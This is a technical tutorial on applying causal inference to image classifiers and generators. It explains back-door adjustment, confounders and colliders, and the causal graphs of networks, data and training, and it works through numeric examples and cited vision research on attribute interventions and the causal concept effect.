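# Explaining and improving image networks with causal graphs, interventions and back-door adjustment

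## Causal graphs, interventions and back-door adjustment

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label such as "bird" or "sofa"; an image generator is a network that produces pictures. Both learn from large collections of photographs and pick up patterns that have little to do with the object pictured. *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the typical example of recognition models that tend to label pictures showing sky as "bird" because birds and sky usually appear together in the training data. Causal inference, a branch of statistics with roots in genetics, economics and epidemiology, offers a way to describe this error and, under certain assumptions, correct it. Computer vision researchers use it to find which attributes of an image (nameable properties such as background,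 pose or colour) change a network's output, and to train networks that rely less on what usually appears alongside an object.

The borrowed theory distinguishes seeing from doing. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of it, sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). For photographs, a question of association is how often pictures with a feather-like texture carry the label "bird". A question of intervention is how often pictures would carry that label if somebody put the texture into them. A counterfactual question is whether a particular photograph that an annotator labelled "bird" would have received the same label without the texture. According to Pearl, passive observation alone cannot answer an interventional question, however large the dataset. Answering one requires either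 an experiment or a set of assumptions about what causes what.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value from its direct causes. Take three variables for a collection of photographs. C is the context, either sky or ground. X records whether a feather-like texture appears. Y is the label that an annotator writes down after looking at the picture. The model is then

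c = f_C(u_C)
x = f_X(c, u_X)
y = f_Y(x, c, u_Y)

where each u stands for background factors that the modeller leaves unexplained: where the photographer travelled, how good the lens was, how tired the annotator was. The functions may take any form. Drawing an arrow from every variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left gives the causal graph, here C → X, C → Y and X → Y. The first arrow is there because what the camera points at affects which textures turn up. The second is there because the annotator uses the background too: a feathery patch in the sky is almost certainly a bird, while on the ground it may be dry grass.

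Most of the assumptions are in the missing arrows. *An Introduction to Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2009) points out that an arrow allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero, while leaving an arrow out assumes there is none. No arrow runs from Y to X, because writing "bird" in a file does not alter the pixels. An assumption that is much easier to get wrong is that the three background terms are independent of one another, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables at once.

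Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, structural equations each describe a separate mechanism that stays the same when someone changes another. This makes it possible to define an intervention, do(X = x), which replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, the intervention removes only the arrows into X. If X = x means that a photograph shows a certain texture and Y is its label, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of labels among photographs that happened to show the texture, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution that would result if all the photographs showed it, whatever their background. The average causal effect of X is the difference in the mean of Y between two interventions that set X to different values.

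### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Why the two distributions differ depends on the other variables that connect X and Y, and on which way their arrows point.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Context is a confounder in the photographs above because sky makes both the texture and the label "bird" more likely. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. The hour of the day changes the apparent colour of a fire engine in a photograph, and the colour may change the classifier's answer, so colour mediates part of the effect of the hour. Holding colour fixed while studying the hour removes that part of the effect.

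Correlations do not distinguish confounders from mediators. Statisticians long tried to define a confounder as any variable associated with both treatment and outcome, but Pearl objects that a mediator, which lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome, also meets that definition without being a confounder. The analyst therefore has to choose the direction of the arrows in the causal graph before deciding which variables to hold fixed.

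A collider is a variable at which two arrows on a path meet. Suppose an online archive keeps a photograph if it is sharp or if it shows a rare species. Inclusion in the archive is then a collider. Sharpness and rarity may be unrelated among all photographs, but they are negatively correlated in the archive, because every blurred photograph there shows a rare species. This is Berkson's paradox, which arises whenever someone selects or conditions on a common effect of independent causes. Anyone who trains a network on the archive conditions on the collider, perhaps without realizing it. In *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) adjust for surrounding objects when they train a network to describe regions of an image. To reduce the risk of conditioning on a collider, they discard training samples in which an automatic test points strongly to one.

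A back-door path from X to Y begins with an arrow into X, as in X ← C → Y. Such a path can produce a correlation between X and Y that is not due to any effect of X. A set of variables S blocks a path if S contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path contains a collider and S includes neither that collider nor any of its descendants. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, S is sufficient for adjustment if no member of S is a descendant of X and S blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

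Both conditions matter in image models. In *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) draw a graph for a classifier in which context C affects the image X, both C and X affect an image-specific representation of context M, and both X and M affect the label Y. The back-door path is X ← C → M → Y. Holding M fixed would block this path, but M is an effect of X and mediates part of X's influence on Y, so the first condition rules M out and the variable to adjust for is C.

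The second condition explains why adjusting for every available variable is a bad policy. Suppose that sharpness in the archive example also affects how much feather texture shows, and that annotators leave rare species unlabelled more often than common ones. This creates the path texture ← sharpness → archived ← rarity → label, which carries a correlation only if we condition on the collider "archived". Controlling for archive membership therefore introduces a bias, even though membership looks like a natural control because it is not a descendant of texture and may well correlate with both texture and label.

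### The adjustment formula

In the graph with context C, texture X and label Y, the set {C} meets both conditions. The formula for the effect of X can then be derived in two steps.

The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes:

P(c, x, y) = P(c) P(x | c) P(y | x, c).

The first step is the intervention. Under do(X = x), context no longer has any say in whether the texture appears, so the factor P(x | c) drops out while the other two stay as they were:

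P(c, y | do(x)) = P(c) P(y | x, c).

The second step sums over the contexts:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c).

This is back-door adjustment. Each value of the variable adjusted for is a stratum, so the formula takes the share of "bird" labels among textured photographs within each stratum and averages the shares according to how common the strata are. Ordinary probability theory gives a nearly identical expression for conditioning:

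P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x).

Adjustment differs from conditioning only in that it weights each context by its overall frequency, P(c), instead of its frequency given the texture, P(c | x).

An invented collection of 1,000 photographs shows how much this can matter.

| | Sky | Ground | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Photographs with the texture | 240 | 60 | 300 |
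| Photographs with the texture and the label "bird" | 216 | 30 | 246 |
| Share of textured photographs labelled "bird" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Of the 300 photographs with the texture, 246 carry the label "bird", so P(bird | texture) = 0.82. Sky accounts for 240 of those 300, and the same figure comes out as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5. But sky makes up only 0.3 of the whole collection. With that weight,

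P(bird | do(texture)) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

The model predicts that if the texture were added to all 1,000 photographs, annotators would label 620 of them "bird". This proportion, 0.62, is 0.20 lower than the observed P(bird | texture), and the sky accounts for the difference. Calculating the average causal effect also requires P(bird | do(no texture)), which we can estimate from the labels of the 60 sky photographs and 640 ground photographs that lack the texture.

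Back-door adjustment can raise a probability as well as lower it. Wang and colleagues compared conditional probabilities with and without adjustment, using the object labels of MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. Toilets mostly appear with sinks and seldom with chairs, so P(person | toilet) depends largely on pictures that contain sinks. Adjustment weights chairs and other objects by their overall frequency instead, which makes P(person | do(toilet)) higher than P(person | toilet). P(sink | do(hair dryer)), however, is lower than P(sink | hair dryer).

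The formula needs positivity: every value of the cause under study must be able to occur in every stratum. Had none of the 700 ground photographs shown the texture, the share of "bird" labels among textured ground photographs would be 0/0, and the adjustment would have to put a weight of 0.7 on it. An equivalent form of the formula, which Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, use for a different confounder, makes the dependence visible:

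P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y, x | c) P(c) / P(x | c).

The estimate now divides by P(x | c), so this probability must be above zero, a requirement called positivity. Even when it is met, a small P(x | c) makes the estimate sensitive to a few labels. Only 60 of the 700 ground photographs show the texture, so each of them counts as almost twelve photographs, while each textured sky photograph counts as 1.25. If annotators had labeled five fewer of the textured ground photographs "bird", the estimate would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.56. The same change among the textured sky photographs would have lowered it only to 0.61. Positivity is implausible when X is a whole image instead of a single texture, since a picture filled with sky cannot occur in the ground stratum.

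The table cannot be used to check the graph. Pearl uses this same three-variable graph to show why: every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, so the graph implies nothing that the data could contradict. If the arrow between C and X were reversed, so that X affects C, context would become a mediator and the right answer from the same 1,000 photographs would be 0.82. The reversed arrow is implausible because a feathery texture does not put sky into a photograph, but we know this from photography, not from the counts. An unrecorded confounder would also make the answer wrong, and the table would not reveal it. A long lens, for instance, brings out feather detail and may also help the annotator recognise a bird. Liu and colleagues regard this as a general difficulty for back-door adjustment in vision, because researchers must identify and observe the confounder beforehand and often cannot.

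### Carrying out an intervention and computing it

We can estimate P(bird | do(texture)) by pasting the texture into photographs, showing them to annotators and counting the labels. We can also estimate it without changing the photographs, by applying the back-door adjustment formula to the table.

An experiment does not require anyone to know the confounders. If a coin toss decides which photographs receive the texture, context no longer predicts it, P(c | x) equals P(c), and the formulas for conditioning and adjustment give the same result. However, the manipulation must be clean. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, describes the operator as a minimally invasive intervention, one that sets X and leaves all other relationships unaltered. A pasted texture with a visible seam does not meet this standard, because the annotator may react to the seam. Experiments also cover only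 the actions that were tried. Predicting the effect of an untried action requires a causal model, as Pearl argues for machines that learn by trial and error. Back-door adjustment needs no new images or physical manipulation, but it depends entirely on the graph, a recorded confounder and positivity.

Vision researchers often mark this contrast with the word "physical", but three papers from 2020 use it for different things. For Zhang and colleagues, a physical intervention means photographing objects in every context, such as any sofa in any surroundings. They consider this impossible in practice and call their own use of back-door adjustment "virtual". Wang and colleagues use the word for rotation and other image augmentation (random alterations of training images), which they liken to a randomised trial. They call their own computed intervention "imaginative". Tang and colleagues use it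 for re-balancing the training data by re-sampling or re-weighting, so that classes with many examples do not dominate.

These actions remove different arrows from the causal graph. Photographing sofas everywhere breaks the link between object and surroundings. Rotating a photograph at random breaks the link between orientation and everything else, but a rotated bird still has sky behind it, so the confounding by context remains. Re-balancing changes how much each class counts in training without changing any scene or pixel. Tang and colleagues interpret re-balancing as holding constant a bias in the network's internal features towards the common classes. That is a further claim about the effect of training, and it doesn't follow from the re-balancing alone.

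From here on, a physical intervention is one that somebody carries out by changing a scene, an image, a unit inside a network or a training set, and recording the result. All three examples are physical interventions, as long as we specify what changed. A virtual intervention is one whose result we compute from existing data, such as the figure of 0.62.

Where both are feasible, an experiment can test the back-door estimate. Pearl recommends such comparisons for models whose assumptions observational data cannot refute. Suppose someone pasted the texture into all 1,000 photographs and annotators labelled 450 of them "bird" instead of the predicted 620. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance. Either the graph lacks a confounder or the pasting changed something besides the texture, and finding out which would require a second experiment with a better pasting method.

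## Drawing the causal graph of a network and its data

The figure of 0.62 for the feathered photographs came from a graph of how annotators choose labels. A graph of how a trained classifier labels the same photographs would have different arrows, and a graph of how that classifier learned would have both different arrows and different variables. Vision researchers call each of these "the causal graph", and some papers combine parts of two in one drawing. Several disputes about single arrows are actually about which graph the arrow belongs to.

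### Three graphs under one name

The network graph describes one trained classifier, with arrows from attributes to the image and from the image to the prediction. The data graph omits the classifier. In it, context affects what a picture shows and, in most authors' versions, its label. The training graph has arrows from the conditions of training, such as the pre-training photographs and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the network's weights), to the features that the network learns. Tang and colleagues' graph, in which the optimiser's momentum is a confounder, is a training graph.

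| Graph | Main arrows | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Network | attributes → image → prediction | Which attributes change this classifier's answers? |
| Data | context → image, context → label, image → label | Which label would a changed picture have received? |
| Training | optimiser, training data → learned features → prediction | How would the classifier differ if someone had trained it differently? |

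Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, draw a graph that connects the training graph to the network graph. Reference annotations affect the training data, the training data affect the weights, and the weights and the input picture together determine the output. As a physical intervention on the training set, they trained three networks of the same design to tell cats from dogs. One learned from the original pictures, one from only dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, and one from the opposite pairing. The network trained on dark cats classified 93.92% of test pictures correctly when the colours matched its training and 45.78% when they were reversed. For the network trained on the original pictures, the two figures were 92.52% and 89.22%.

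These accuracies do not show what decided a network's prediction for a particular picture, so Penzel and Denzler edited the fur colour in a picture of a dog and fed the edited versions to all three networks. The predictions of both networks with biased training changed, while the third network still predicted "dog". Editing the picture is an intervention in the network graph, provided that it changed little besides the fur.

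### Fixing the whole image

After training, the weights are constant and the prediction is a function of the image, ŷ = F(x). The sky may have influenced where the photographer pointed the camera, but it can affect the prediction only through the pixels. No common cause therefore confounds the effect of the image on the prediction, and P(ŷ | do(X = x)) equals P(ŷ | X = x). The exception is a network that also receives another input, such as a caption or a location.

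Confounding returns when the cause of interest is a single attribute. In the feather example, context affects both the texture and the rest of the picture, so there is a back-door path texture ← context → rest of the image → prediction. The cats and dogs show how misleading such associations can be. The network trained on the original pictures was right on 92.52% of dark cats and light dogs, so it must have classified most of the dark animals as cats and most of the light ones as dogs. Comparing the two colours in that test set would suggest that fur colour almost entirely determines the prediction, yet the same network was right 89.22% of the time with the colours reversed. The experimenters created the association between fur and species by how they selected the pictures. Adjusting for species would remove it, but the set contains no dark dogs, so positivity fails.

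Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derive the corresponding result for labels. Let X = (X₁, …, Xₘ) be the pixels of an image and Y the label. An unobserved common cause C, which they describe as the design of the image, makes the pixels correlate. Annotators label by looking at the image and use nothing else, so there are arrows from C to the pixels and from the pixels to Y, but none from C to Y. To intervene on a feature f(X), we keep the design as it is and change the pixels until the feature has the value z:

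P(y | do(f(X) = z)) = Σ_c Σ_x P(y | do(x), c) P(x | c, f(X) = z) P(c).

Suppose first that the feature is the entire image, f(X) = X. The middle factor is then 1 for the image z and 0 for every other image, which leaves Σ_c P(y | do(z), c) P(c). Because the label depends on nothing but the image, P(y | do(z), c) is simply P(y | z). It can move outside the sum, and the P(c) add up to 1:

P(y | do(X = z)) = P(y | X = z).

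Now suppose that the intervention sets every pixel except X₁. Wang and Jordan assume that the pixels are independent of one another given C, so X₁ keeps the distribution P(x₁ | c):

P(y | do(X₂, …, Xₘ = z)) = Σ_c Σ_x₁ P(y | x₁, z) P(x₁ | c) P(c) = Σ_c P(y | z, c) P(c).

This is back-door adjustment for C. Leaving one pixel free is enough to reintroduce confounding, because C affects both that pixel and the others, and that pixel can affect the label.

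Many vision papers adjust for context while taking X to be the whole image. If the label depends on the image alone, P(y | x, c) equals P(y | x) in every stratum, and averaging over strata just returns P(y | x). For the adjustment to change anything, there must be some route from context to label that bypasses the pixels. The image must also not determine the context, or positivity fails.

Even without confounding, Wang and Jordan argue, networks rely on grass or sky because the pixels of real images depend heavily on one another. If pixel j always equals some function g of the others, we can add any multiple of xⱼ − g(other pixels) to a fitted function without changing its value on any training image. The resulting functions give different outputs when someone edits pixel j. A network may learn any of them, including one that relies on the background, and adjusting for a confounder does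 not address this. Wang and Jordan can compute the effect of a feature from existing data only under restrictive conditions: C must be recoverable from the image, the feature must depend on a subset of pixels that can take all combinations of values, and each of those combinations must be possible under every value of C. They suggest that a few pixels far apart might form such a subset.

### Whether the image causes the label

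So far the arrow has pointed from image to label. According to Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, the image causes the annotation if editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. Outlines that a radiologist draws around a tumour pass this test, but a laboratory result does not, since nobody in the laboratory looks at the scan.

The direction of the arrow between X and Y matters for any method that uses P(Y | do(X)) as its classifier. If Y causes X and X has no effect on Y, then P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y). Retouching a photograph of a mole does not change the biopsy result, so an interventional classifier would return the same base rate for every photograph. Castro and colleagues show that the direction also matters for semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images to a small labelled set. They argue that when the image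 causes the label, the distribution of images should carry no information about how labels depend on images, so unlabelled images should in principle help little.

Zhang and colleagues, whose segmentation method does use P(Y | do(X)), accept in a footnote that some studies treat the label as the cause of the image. They believe this holds only for labels as simple as the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset. Simplicity seems to be the wrong criterion, because the direction of the arrow depends on how somebody obtained the label. Castro and colleagues describe two sets of labels for the same skin lesions, both simpler than ten digits. A biopsy result stands for the disease that produced the lesion's appearance, so the arrow runs from label to image. A visual verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" is based on the image, so the arrow runs from image to label.

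The same holds for digits. If a writer decides to write a 7, writes it and records "7" from memory, later changes to the strokes cannot affect the record. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) describes the data this way, with the writer's intention coming first. If a reader labels the finished digit, the strokes do affect the label. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) treats MNIST labels this way, as the outcome of an experiment. In its experiments, online workers judged whether pictures contained a given digit, and a program learned to edit the pictures as little as possible while changing the answer. This comes close to carrying out Castro and colleagues' test. Both accounts fit into one chain, intention → strokes → reader's label, and differ only in which end of it supplied Y.

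Papers define "anticausal" in opposite ways, so it is safer to check which way the arrow points in the graph. Castro and colleagues call a task anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effect. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025), which models coloured digits with an arrow from label to image, defines the word as predicting effects from causes.

Some labels depend on more than the image. Castro and colleagues note that a radiologist writing a report may also have seen blood tests, which can matter more than the scan. If a dataset takes its labels from such reports, its graph needs an arrow to the label from the patient's condition as well as one from the image.

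### Context, labels and predictions

Adjustment for a whole image requires that extra arrow. In *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks*, a review of the graphs in vision papers, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) write that context can affect both images and labels. This is easy to justify for hospital data but much harder for photographs that annotators label from a screen, because whatever context they use is in the picture. The annotators in the feather example also used the background, but the cause under study there was a texture, and the background was free to vary.

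Zhang and colleagues hold that context C cannot affect the labels Y directly, only through the image-specific representation M. They justify the arrow M → Y by noting that context appears in the upper layers of networks trained to classify images. They add that without the arrow, context could not contribute to the labels once the image X is given, so a classifier would never learn to use it. But if a network predicts "sofa" from an image of a floor, this shows only that the floor affects the prediction Ŷ, not whether it affected the annotator who chose the label. A classifier can also learn from context without the arrow, because the floor's pixels are part of X and correlate with the label anyway. If we read Y as the prediction, the arrow becomes plausible, but then the whole image determines Y and there is nothing to adjust for.

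Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, avoid part of this confusion by including the annotator. They say that the pixels cause human annotators to label an image in a certain way, and they reject both "the pixels cause the label" and "the label causes the pixels". Under their description, an arrow from context to label has to represent something that reached the annotator.

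### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Whether a variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider depends on the cause and outcome in question, and mistakes can be costly. Imagine a camera behind a window that photographs 800 parked cars. A coin toss decides whether a sprinkler wets the glass. Water often blurs the picture, and a trained network misses more cars in blurred pictures. Afterwards an engineer saves some pictures to a folder, with a preference for wet windows and missed cars. The graph is

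sprinkler → blur → prediction
sprinkler → folder ← prediction.

The sprinkler is on for 400 pictures, of which 300 are blurred, and off for another 400, of which 100 are blurred. The network finds the car in 80% of sharp pictures and 40% of blurred ones, whether the glass is wet or dry. It therefore finds 200 of the 400 cars behind wet glass and 280 of the 400 behind dry glass. No arrow points to the sprinkler, so there is no back-door path, and we can compare the two detection rates directly. The sprinkler lowers the detection rate by 0.20, from 0.70 to 0.50.

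The engineer saves half of the pictures that show a wet window or a missed car, and a tenth of the rest. The folder then holds 200 wet-window pictures, with the car found in 100, and 88 dry-window pictures, with the car found in 28.

| Analysis | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Adjusted for blur | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted for folder | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
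| Pictures in the folder only | 0.50 | 0.32 | +0.18 |

Adjusting for blur, the mediator, gives an estimated effect of zero for the sprinkler. This is the correct estimate of the water's effect apart from the blur it causes, but not of its total effect. Adjusting for the folder, the collider, underestimates the effect by about a third. In the folder alone, a wet window appears to help the network, since most of the dry pictures were put there because the network failed on them.

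The mistake can be hard to see in published graphs, because the drawing and the program differ. In *All-in-One Image Restoration via Causal-Deconfounding Wavelet-Disentangled Prompt Network*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) build a network that removes rain, haze, blur and other damage from pictures. In their graph, the type of damage T affects the damage features D, which affect the damaged image X, and T also affects the restored image Y. The back-door path is X ← D ← T → Y. Because classifiers estimate T poorly, Wang and colleagues insert a variable P between T and Y and adjust for P instead. P is a weighted set of frequency bands of the image's features. As drawn, P is not an effect of X, so adjusting for it is legitimate. In the network, however, a module computes P from an attention map of the input's features. That amounts to an arrow X → P, which would make P a mediator between X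 and Y, and the back-door criterion would then rule out adjusting for it.

### Testing an assumed graph

Unlike the fully connected feather graph, a graph with missing arrows implies that certain variables are independent, perhaps after conditioning on others, and data can contradict this. But independence tests may not determine the direction of the remaining arrows. For example, X → M → Y, X ← M ← Y and X ← M → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given M, so no such test can distinguish them. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) warn in *Causal Machine Learning* that many causal assumptions can't be tested with the data at hand, and some can't be tested with any data.

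Even the testable part of a causal graph is hard to check with images, because standard independence tests are designed for variables made up of only a few numbers. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) proposes to convert each image into a short vector with an embedding network, then test whether the vector and another variable are independent given the confounders. Rejecting an independence that the graph implies is evidence against the graph, but failing to reject it is weaker evidence in the graph's favor, because the embedding may have discarded the image detail that depends on the other variable.

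Colliders sometimes reveal the direction of a causal arrow. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses them to test which hidden factors cause the label. Under its assumptions, two factors become more dependent after conditioning on the label only if both cause it. The test requires the factors to be separated first. When an ordinary variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images into a few numbers) replaced the paper's own method of extracting them, the test usually identified either all of the factors or none as causes.

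*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) addresses how many failed independence tests should lead us to reject a causal graph. It compares the graph with copies of itself in which the variables have been randomly swapped. The data should violate fewer of the independences implied by a good graph than of those implied by the shuffled copies. In many of the experiments, graphs from simulated experts and from discovery algorithms did not meet this standard. The number of failures must also be interpreted carefully. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) stresses that the independences in one causal system are related, so several failures may have the same cause.

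Vision researchers have begun to run such checks, though these have been limited in scope so far. For the image-restoration graph, Wang and colleagues applied a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. It indicated that picture content and damage type share a hidden cause, which a second method identified as the environment. This is plausible because scenes with animals make up 39% of their rain pictures and none of their blur or haze pictures. However, the result supports only that connection in the graph, not the arrows from damage type to restored image on which the adjustment depends.

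*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) is more cautious. Its method assumes that the unexplained part of an image is independent of the recorded attributes. The experimenters measured this independence in the values their model inferred and acknowledge that it is imperfect. They also state that images and labels alone cannot rule out hidden common causes in the data.

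### A procedure

Suppose a hospital group has a skin-lesion classifier and wants to know whether the make of camera changes the classifier's output. The question concerns a trained network, so the cause is the make of camera and the outcome Y is the prediction Ŷ. If the group had asked whether the make of camera changes doctors' diagnoses, it would need a data graph.

The next step is to list the variables, including those that determine which pictures enter the collection. Castro and colleagues recommend finding out how annotators worked, how subjects entered the study, and which sites and devices produced the images. Here the variables are hospital, camera, disease, image, prediction and referral for biopsy. Referral is included because the collection contains only biopsied lesions, and doctors order a biopsy only if the picture looks suspicious.

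Each arrow needs a reason from outside the data, and so does each missing arrow. Hospitals buy different cameras and see different patients, so the graph has hospital → camera and hospital → disease. Camera and disease both affect the image, which affects the prediction and the referral. The graph has no arrow from hospital to prediction because the network receives only the image. Leaving out hospital → image assumes that cameras and disease account for all visible differences between hospitals' images.

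The graph has one back-door path, camera ← hospital → disease → image → prediction, and adjusting for disease blocks it. Referral causes a separate problem because it depends on the image, and therefore on the camera, and the collection contains only referred lesions. If one camera makes lesions look darker, doctors will refer milder cases photographed with it, and the comparison will understate the camera's effect. Adjusting for hospital or disease cannot correct this, so the group would need pictures of lesions that doctors did not refer.

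Finally, the group should write down what would refute the graph. Among pictures from the same camera with the same diagnosis, the image should be independent of the hospital. If a test finds a dependence, perhaps because one hospital lays a ruler beside each lesion, the graph lacks an arrow from hospital to image. *DMCD* (2026), a method for building causal graphs, treats such mismatches as signals for revision. The group should then test the revised graph on new pictures. With the new arrow, disease no longer blocks every back-door path, so the group has to adjust for hospital instead of disease. That works only if each hospital uses both cameras.

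## Changing image attributes and measuring a classifier's response

The hospital group could avoid adjustment by photographing each lesion with both cameras. Disease and hospital are then the same within each pair, so a systematic difference between the classifier's two outputs is an effect of the camera. This works even if each hospital in the old collection used only one make of camera. The hard part is making pairs that differ in the chosen attribute and in nothing else that affects the network.

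### Estimating an effect from image pairs

The experimenter begins by naming the attribute, the two values to compare and the population of images that the answer should cover. "Background" is too vague for this purpose, whereas "sand instead of grass behind the animal" tells somebody what to produce. The next step is to draw n images at random from that population, make a second version of each, and run both versions through the network without changing its weights. Let F(x) be the output of interest, such as the probability of "dog", or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of the change on image i is

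dᵢ = F(xᵢ′) − F(xᵢ).

The mean of the dᵢ estimates the average causal effect. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ.

Suppose an experimenter replaces grass with sand in 400 photographs and counts the classifier's correct answers:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| Wrong before the edit | 16 | 64 | 80 |
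| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. To find the uncertainty in this drop, we score each pair −1 if the answer went from right to wrong, 1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is (16 − 40)/400 = −0.06. The mean squared score is 56/400 = 0.14, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364 and the standard error is √(0.1364/400) ≈ 0.0185. The 95% interval for the drop, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is about 2.4 to 9.6 percentage points.

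If the experimenter treated the two versions as separate samples of 400, the interval would run from 0.2 to 11.8 points. Pairing narrows the interval because most of what makes a photograph easy or hard for the network remains after the edit and cancels in the difference.

Accuracy fell by a net 6 points, but 14% of the photographs changed between right and wrong, so it is better to report the number of changes in each direction. Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong label replaces another, which is a good reason to record the probabilities as well.

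The interval accounts only for the random choice of photographs. If the 400 pairs were ten edits of each of 40 photographs, they would not be independent, and the experimenter should average the ten differences for each photograph and set n to 40. A larger sample does not correct for flawed edits. If the editing tool leaves a halo around every animal, adding photographs narrows the interval, but the estimate still includes the halo's effect on the classifier.

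### Ways of making the pairs

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled photography | High for every scene | Full | Limited to what someone can move, light or swap | Light or framing shifts between shots |
| Rendering from a 3D model | High at first, then low | Depends on the model | Exact | Results may not carry over to photographs |
| Masking or pasting | Very low | Low | Exact about place | Edges and blank patches are new features |
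| Generative editing | Low | Often high | Loose | The edit changes other attributes |
| Deep structural causal model | High, since it needs a graph, recorded attributes and training | Moderate | Follows the graph | The graph is wrong or lacks a confounder |

Taking photographs is slow, but the images are realistic. Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as they turned on a turntable. They gave the pictures and ten descriptions to CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. On average, the match with the correct animal was best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. The scores for the wrong animals peaked near the angles where the correct animal scored worst. With three toys the result is only a demonstration, but each toy certainly remained the same animal as the angle changed.

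Masking takes the least effort of these methods. The experimenter covers part of an image with grey, noise or some other filling and records how the output changes. In one comparison, Penzel and Denzler moved a grey square of 9 × 9 pixels across a picture of a dog, four pixels at a time. Covering the head had the greatest effect on the output of the cat and dog networks described earlier. This locates the important region but doesn't show whether the networks responded to the fur colour, the ears or the shape of the head. Besides hiding what it covers, a grey square adds a flat surface and four sharp edges. A generative model can fill the hole more naturally, but it learned from photographs what usually belongs there, so it may reintroduce the confounding.

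An adversarial perturbation is at the other extreme from a large grey square. It is a change to the pixels, usually too faint for people to notice, chosen to change the network's answer. If a network's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, Σ wⱼxⱼ, then raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε raises the score by ε Σ|wⱼ|. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the score rises by about 5.9. If the sign of each change were random instead, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.015.

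An adversarial perturbation is an intervention on the image, and it shows that the altered pixels affect the prediction. It does not estimate an average causal effect, because the search uses the network to choose the change. The pattern also does not usually correspond to an attribute that anyone could name. Attribute experiments can have a similar problem, since an edit that looks clean to a person may contain faint patterns that affect the prediction.

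### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, apply the average causal effect to attributes, which they call concepts. In their version of the network graph, a generating process g produces the image I from attributes C₀, …, Cₖ, and f is the classifier. The attributes may share hidden causes. With ε standing for everything else that shapes the picture,

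I = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε),

and the causal concept effect of an attribute that is either present (1) or absent (0) is

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

The definition needs the subscript g because different processes for setting an attribute can have different effects on the same classifier. For example, pasting the same cut-out car into every street scene is a different process from the one by which cars end up in streets. The definition also assumes that one attribute can be set without changing the others, which fails when two attributes exclude each other.

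Goyal and colleagues motivate the measure with a dataset in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. A classifier may have learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars, so erasing the cars would barely change its output. An explanation based on correlations could still name "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle".

One demonstration of the problem used pictures of a single red or green bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one version of the dataset, colour and orientation were unrelated. In the other, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Because the experimenters drew the bars, they could flip the colour in every test image without changing the bar's position or width, then average the changes in the network's output. This average, the causal concept effect of colour,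 was zero in both versions, so even the network trained on the biased data had learned to ignore colour.

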